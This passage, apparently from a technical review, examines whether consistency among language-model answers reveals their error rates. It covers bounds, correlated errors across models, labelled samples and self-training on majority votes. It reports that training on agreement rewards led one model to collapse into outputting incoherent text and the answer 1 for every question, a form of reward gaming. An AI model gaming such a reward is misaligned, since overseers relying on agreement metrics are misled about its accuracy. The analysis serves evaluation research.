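Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer unchanging ones. They also tested whether other signals could find the unchanging errors. One method measures how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varies. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, it scored 0.88 at telling varying errors from right answers but 0.46 for unchanging errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations scored 0.79 on unchanging errors, and adding a second model's activations raised this to 0.87. But such a classifier needs training answers already labelled right or wrong.

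*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of its answers on average. At least 11% of its answers were therefore wrong, but its most common answer was wrong on 52% of questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was less consistent but more accurate. Its inconsistency shows that at least 21% of its answers were wrong, and its most common answer was wrong on 42% of questions.

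Some of these errors depend on the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of them. Reordering can therefore expose errors that repeating the question does not, though 136 of the consistent errors in the financial data remained after reordering.

Reasoning before answering reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, switching it on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match, typically by 13 percentage points. The share of questions on which the model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Both changes would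 reduce the number of consistency violations a tester sees, but only the second means the model makes fewer errors.

### An upper bound from independent errors

An upper bound on the error rate requires an assumption about how errors occur. If two yes/no answerers make independent errors at the same rate e, below one half, and disagree on 18% of questions, the earlier formula v = 2e(1 − e) gives an error rate of 10%.

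Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, prove an upper bound that doesn't require the two error rates to be equal. *Co-training* is a way of learning from unlabelled data with two classifiers that each use a different part of every item. For example, to decide whether a name in a text refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one classifier might use the name and the other the words around it. The theorem assumes that the two parts are independent once we know the correct label. If we already know that a name refers to a place, then knowing which name it is must not help us predict the words around it.

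Let d be the share of items labelled "place" by the second classifier to which the first gives some other label. With unlimited data and classifiers that always answer, the theorem states that the first classifier's error rate on real places is at most

d/(1 − 2d).

The same must hold for every label, and each d must be below one half. This rules out two classifiers that agree only because they give every item the same label.

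The proof starts with the items that the second classifier labels "place". The first classifier labels a share 1 − d of them "place" and a share d something else, so the first share exceeds the second by 1 − 2d. Items that are not places can't add to this difference because, under the independence assumption, the first classifier labels them something else more often than not. Real places must therefore make up at least a share 1 − 2d of the items. Independence also implies that the first classifier errs on these places as often as on any others. Its errors on them can't exceed the share d of items on which the two classifiers differ, so its error rate on places is at most d divided by 1 − 2d.

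If two yes/no labels are balanced and the classifiers disagree on 18% of the cases under each, the bound is 0.18/0.64, or about 28%. The actual error rate would be 10% if both classifiers were equally accurate. For smaller samples, Dasgupta and colleagues add a margin for chance.

The theorem doesn't rule out that both classifiers have swapped the labels, so that every "yes" means "no". The paper recommends using a small number of labelled items to settle this. It also describes the independence assumption as "at best only approximately true in practice".

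### Errors that models share

The assumption that models err independently was far from true in the financial data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 4,264 observations in common. If their errors had been independent, both baseline answers would have been wrong in about 45 of them. Both were wrong in 282, which is 6.3 times as many. Zhang and colleagues report 3.5 times as many because they count only the 159 of these in which both models were also consistent, although the expected 45 includes shared errors of any kind.

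We can add shared errors to the formula for disagreement. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong together. If both have error rate e, they are both wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of the questions. For yes/no questions,

v = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

If the two models have equal error rates, an expected count of 45 corresponds to an error rate of about 10.3% for each. The 282 shared errors then give a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors. If the models choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, they disagree on 7.3% of the observations. From that disagreement, a tester who assumed independent errors would infer an error rate of 3.8%, which is barely above the proven lower bound of 3.7% and far below 10.3%.

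With a correlation of 0.6, the 18% disagreement from the earlier example would imply an error rate of 34% instead of 10%. That is above the co-training bound of 28%, so the bound can fail when errors are shared. The correlation cannot be determined from the disagreement rate alone.

The evidence for dependence in the financial data is weaker than the number of observations suggests, because one question can appear in up to ten of them. Some dependence is unavoidable, since hard questions cause errors in both models. But other studies find similar correlations, and difficulty doesn't seem to explain them fully. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known preference. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.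 They made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult smaller models found each pair, the average correlation among six leading models was still about 0.47.

Using leading models from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. Their average error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. Disagreements in such a pair expose more of the leading model's errors, but many of the disagreements will come from the small model's own mistakes.

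*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. In one of its datasets, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

The overlap isn't always this large. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen consistently gave the same wrong answer. Llama was much larger, and the questions were open-ended, so there were many ways to be wrong. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on four-option questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

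### When disagreement equals error

Another assumption, calibration, lets us estimate the error rate without assuming that models are independent. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) explains why two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random seeds, tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong. Suppose we could train the same network many times. The resulting group of networks is *calibrated* if, among all the images that 70% of them call a cat, 70% really are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and label.

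In a task with two labels, if a share q of the networks call an image a cat, two randomly chosen networks disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the group is calibrated, a share q of all such images are cats, and a random network is wrong about each of these with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are not cats, and a random network is wrong about each of these with probability q. The average error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). The two rates match because the correct labels are distributed like the answers of one more network.

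If the calibration is perfect, the expected error rate equals the disagreement rate v, twice the lower bound of v/2. If it is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error, which adds up the deviations over all percentages. In one experiment with networks that saw the same images in different orders, the error rate was 33.5%, the disagreement rate 30.2% and the calibration error about 10 points, so the guarantee allowed an error rate of up to about 40%.

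Measuring the calibration error requires labels, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge would defeat the purpose. Kirsch and Gal (2022) add in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a tester would most want to rely on it.

Language models can come close to this equality or be far from it. In the financial data, two answers picked from the four in an observation differ about 5% to 10% of the time, depending on how the inconsistent answers split. The baseline error rate of 8.7% lies within that range, so disagreement would have been a reasonable estimate of it. For GPT-4.1 on the science questions, two answers to the same question differ at most 22% of the time, because the most common answer makes up 89% of the total. Yet that answer was wrong 52% of the time. Without labels, a tester could not have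 known which of the two cases applied.

### Labelling a sample

The remaining option is to find the correct answers to some of the questions. A random sample gives an upper limit on the error rate without assuming independence or calibration. The tester learns most about the gap between the inconsistency rate and the error rate by sampling from the consistent observations, because comparing answers can't detect errors there.

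In the financial data, 5.8% of the consistent observations were wrong, so labeling a sample of 50 would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. About 530 labels would usually put the estimated error rate within two percentage points of the true rate, and about 2,100 would usually put it within one.

Suppose the tester labels 200 consistent observations and finds 12 errors, or 6%. With 95% confidence, at most about 9.5% of all the consistent observations are wrong. The tester can also label 100 of the inconsistent ones. If 34 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate for all baseline answers is

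0.897 × 6% + 0.103 × 34% ≈ 8.9%,

which is close to the actual 8.7%.

One correct answer is often enough to label all four answers in an observation, because the variants are supposed to have the same answer or one that follows from it. But the tester should sample different questions, since labelling ten observations of the same question adds little information beyond labelling one. The questions should also be of the kind people will use the model to answer. Consistent errors made up 3.8% of the observations for CFA Level 1 and 7.5% for FinQA, so a sample from CFA Level 1 would have underestimated the rate for FinQA by about half. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a new sample for each field before anyone relies on agreement, and suggest reporting the error rate among the answers that passed the consistency check.

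The answer key has to be right. Ding found that a minority of the science questions seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. A model that always answers such a question correctly looks consistently wrong. When only 5.8% of the consistent observations appear to be errors, a key that is wrong on about 2% of the questions could account for a third of them. The tester can reduce this risk by having an expert recheck the questions on which the model's answers agree with each other but not with the key.

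## A fixed probe set followed through self-training

A tester can also use inconsistency to follow one model over time. In self-training, developers ask a model questions that have no answer key, train it on its own answers, and repeat with the new version. If they run the same probe set after every round and the inconsistency rate falls, training has either corrected some of the model's errors or made them consistent.

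For yes/no pairs, the formula e = v/2 + s separates the two causes. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the relation | 20 | 4 |
| Pairs with both answers wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 75 | 78 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Actual error rate | 15% | 20% |

The lower bound fell by four fifths while the error rate rose by a third. A broken pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so training can make it consistent by correcting the wrong answer or by making the right one wrong. If no other pairs changed, 3 of the 16 pairs that became consistent ended up right and 13 ended up wrong, which added a net ten errors. The error rate would have fallen to 7% if all 16 had ended up right and risen to 23% if all had ended up wrong, but the lower bound would be 2% in every case.

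### Training that rewards agreement

Some methods train a model directly to agree with itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't, and reinforcement learning made rewarded answers more likely.

The average reward is M, the share of answers that match the most common one. As with sampled programs, 1 − M is the best lower bound on the error rate for repeated answers to a question. Training a model for this reward therefore trains it to lower the bound, whether or not it makes fewer errors.

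He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the reward does to a single question. Let p be the share of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. If training on a fixed majority answer continued until it could gain no more, the odds p/(1 − p) would be multiplied by

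e^(1/β).

Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step increases its share.

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the majority answer starts with a 40% share and β is 1. The next table compares what happens if that answer is right with what happens if it is wrong and the right answer starts with 30%.

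| Full updates | Lower bound | Error rate, majority right | Error rate, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 92% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 97% |

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a majority vote can go wrong. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer by chance, or that answer may be wrong. Sampling more answers before each vote reduces only the first risk. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 30% of the time, a majority vote among 65 samples is wrong more than 99% of the time.

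### Early gains

Even so, the method often works well at first. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on each benchmark's questions without the answers. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

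The gains also exceeded what a model could achieve by learning to repeat its original majority answers. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training.

Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by what they call a "lucky hit". At the start, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them. So even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

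Scattered errors also make the lower bound tight. A share of 16.6% proves that at least 83% of the answers were wrong, and the measured error rate, under slightly different sampling settings, was about 87%. Both advantages shrink as training concentrates the answers. If a wrong answer reaches a 90% share, at least 90% of the rewards for that question are incorrect, and disagreement proves only that at least 10% of the answers are wrong.

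*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers another explanation, based on how training on one question affects the others. It reports that, with batches of ordinary size, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from other questions, so wrong votes do little damage if they push the model in unrelated directions. In five models, these directions were as unrelated as those random rewards would have produced. The result describes single training steps, and models trained with correct answers still performed better in the end.

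Experiments by He and colleagues on single questions fit this account. They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already had. But training on any one of six problems it mostly got wrong led it to solve two problems it had not trained on.

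### When agreement and accuracy part

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also rewarded agreement with the majority answer, but trained for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its accuracy on three competition tests not used in training. After training on two of the three question sets, accuracy roughly doubled, rising about as far as it did in training with correct answers.

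The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose at the usual pace for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, at about the time the reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model produced incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question. This output earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7B model collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes.

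He et al. found the same pattern when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training on agreement matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy and the accuracy of the rewards both fell. They tried five rewards that need no answer key and varied four training settings. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

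Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, came closest to following a probe set through training, because they measured agreement and accuracy on the same held-out questions. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked a model the same question about each. The data determine the answer, so the eight answers should match, and a program can compute the correct one. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images as input, on its own majority answers for five types of chart and tested it on two other types, pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis.

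Agreement on the two held-out types rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 percentage points. A tester without the correct answers would have seen only the improvement in agreement. The experiment covers only one model and one source of artificial charts. Khanbayov and Kurban note that Kaya and colleagues reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with natural images.

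Training can also destroy the link between agreement and correctness. Suppose no single wrong answer to a question ever makes up more than half of the wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than half of all answers, so any answer that does must be right. Training on the majority answer concentrates the wrong answers on one alternative, and the rule stops holding. A tester who measured a safe level of agreement before training can't keep using it afterwards.

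In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), training on majority answers likewise improved accuracy on a mathematics competition before accuracy fell steeply. It did not fall when the researchers used the correct answers to filter out wrong majorities, which suggests that the wrong majorities caused the decline.

Collapse doesn't always happen within a given amount of training. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. They think the model quickly settled on an answer to each question, after which the reward had no further effect. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse over three passes, even when they selected the questions by how often the original model's answers agreed with each other, which requires no answer key.

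### Models that evaluate their own outputs

Developers may also have a model check its own work before they use that work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured whether a model's evaluation agrees with what it set out to produce. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it made a mistake in the rewriting, the answer or both. Even if it picks "none of the above", it may still have made both mistakes.

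Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 3,951 trials covered 491 concepts. They rescaled the agreement rates so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For medical concepts, they compared these rates with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier model answers.

The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. At the same accuracy on medical exam questions, a 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.036 after allowing for repeated measurements of the same models and concepts), and removing one of the 12 tests weakened the association considerably.

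The association also holds only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Mancoridis and Hitzig trained no models, so their result doesn't show that making a model more consistent causes more mistakes. But it is evidence against assuming that the most self-consistent of several models is the most reliable. They add that the tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, because a model that approves everything it writes would score well on many of them.

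### What a change in the lower bound proves

If the lower bound rises from 5% to 12% between two rounds, the error rate may still have fallen, for example from 30% to 12%. The new bound proves that the error rate has risen if it exceeds an earlier error rate known for the same probe set. For example, if the tester had graded every answer in the first round and found 8% wrong, a later bound of 12% would prove a rise of at least four percentage points. If the 8% came from a labelled sample, the new bound would have to exceed the estimate's upper confidence limit.

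A fall in the bound does not show whether the error rate rose or fell, even if the earlier rate is known. With yes/no pairs, a bound of 2% allows any error rate from 2% to 98%.

For yes/no pairs, comparing rounds cannot prove that the error rate rose or fell without outside information. Swapping every yes and no in the answer key preserves the required relation within each pair but changes each round's error rate from e to 1 − e, so a rise of five points becomes a fall of five points. With paraphrases of open questions, the model may never have given a right answer in any round, so its error rate could have been 100% throughout.

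The lower bound from yes/no pairs also cannot exceed 50%, so a rise in violations can never prove that a model has become worse if its error rate was already known to be 50% or more.

### Relations kept out of training

One remedy is to train on some relations and test on others. A model that answers 1 to every question satisfies every rule that two wordings of a question must get the same answer, but it breaks every rule that two answers must differ, such as a rule that adding 3 to one number in a sum must change the total. Including a few rules of the second kind in the test would immediately reveal the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, which paraphrases alone would miss.

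The held-out relation must not follow from the trained ones. If training makes A match B and B match C, then A will match C anyway. Even an independent relation may miss an error that the model repeats in every answer.

Holding relations out of training can also reveal side effects. ArbitrageForecaster, for example, reduced negation failures but increased failures of the "And" check. Holding out only the questions is weaker protection. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, the model's agreement rose on chart types it had not trained on.

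### Newly generated probes

If the probe set leaks into training, the model may learn consistent answers to those particular questions. The tester can avoid this by generating new questions for each round, but a change in the inconsistency rate may then come from the questions instead of the model.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that two versions of a chart were 10.2 percentage points more likely to get different answers if different plotting software had drawn them. Labels on the bars, the style feature with the next largest effect, added 4.3 points. If a tester used two plotting programs in one round and only one in the next, the inconsistency rate could fall without any change in the model. A similar mistake happened in an earlier version of the experiment, when a software fault caused the same program to draw every chart and reversed one of the study's conclusions.

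A tester who saves each version of the model can still compare the old and new versions by also running the old one on the new questions. If the program that generates the questions also computes the correct answers, as it does for the charts, the tester can measure the error rate directly.

### Questions with known answers

Of the three remedies, only checking against known answers can show whether errors are becoming rarer. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at about the same step as on the other tests, so stopping there kept most of the gain. The reward for agreement was still rising at that step, so relying on it would have meant continuing to train.

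An outside check can replace some of the labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. It uses a software tool to verify answers so that the vote can shift away from the wrong one. This works only for questions whose answers a tool can check.

With a fixed probe set, the tester has to find the correct answers only once, because they don't change between rounds. Suppose the tester labels 200 pairs drawn at random from a large probe set with the same proportions as the example at the start of this section. They would expect to find about 60 errors among the 400 answers before training and about 80 after it.

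If only the repaired pairs changed, a rise of 20 errors on the same 200 pairs is about 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. With a different random 200 pairs in each round, the same rise would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Renewing the labelled questions therefore protects against leaks but makes deterioration harder to detect. If the tester keeps the same questions, they and their close variants have to stay out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may improve on those questions while getting worse on the rest.
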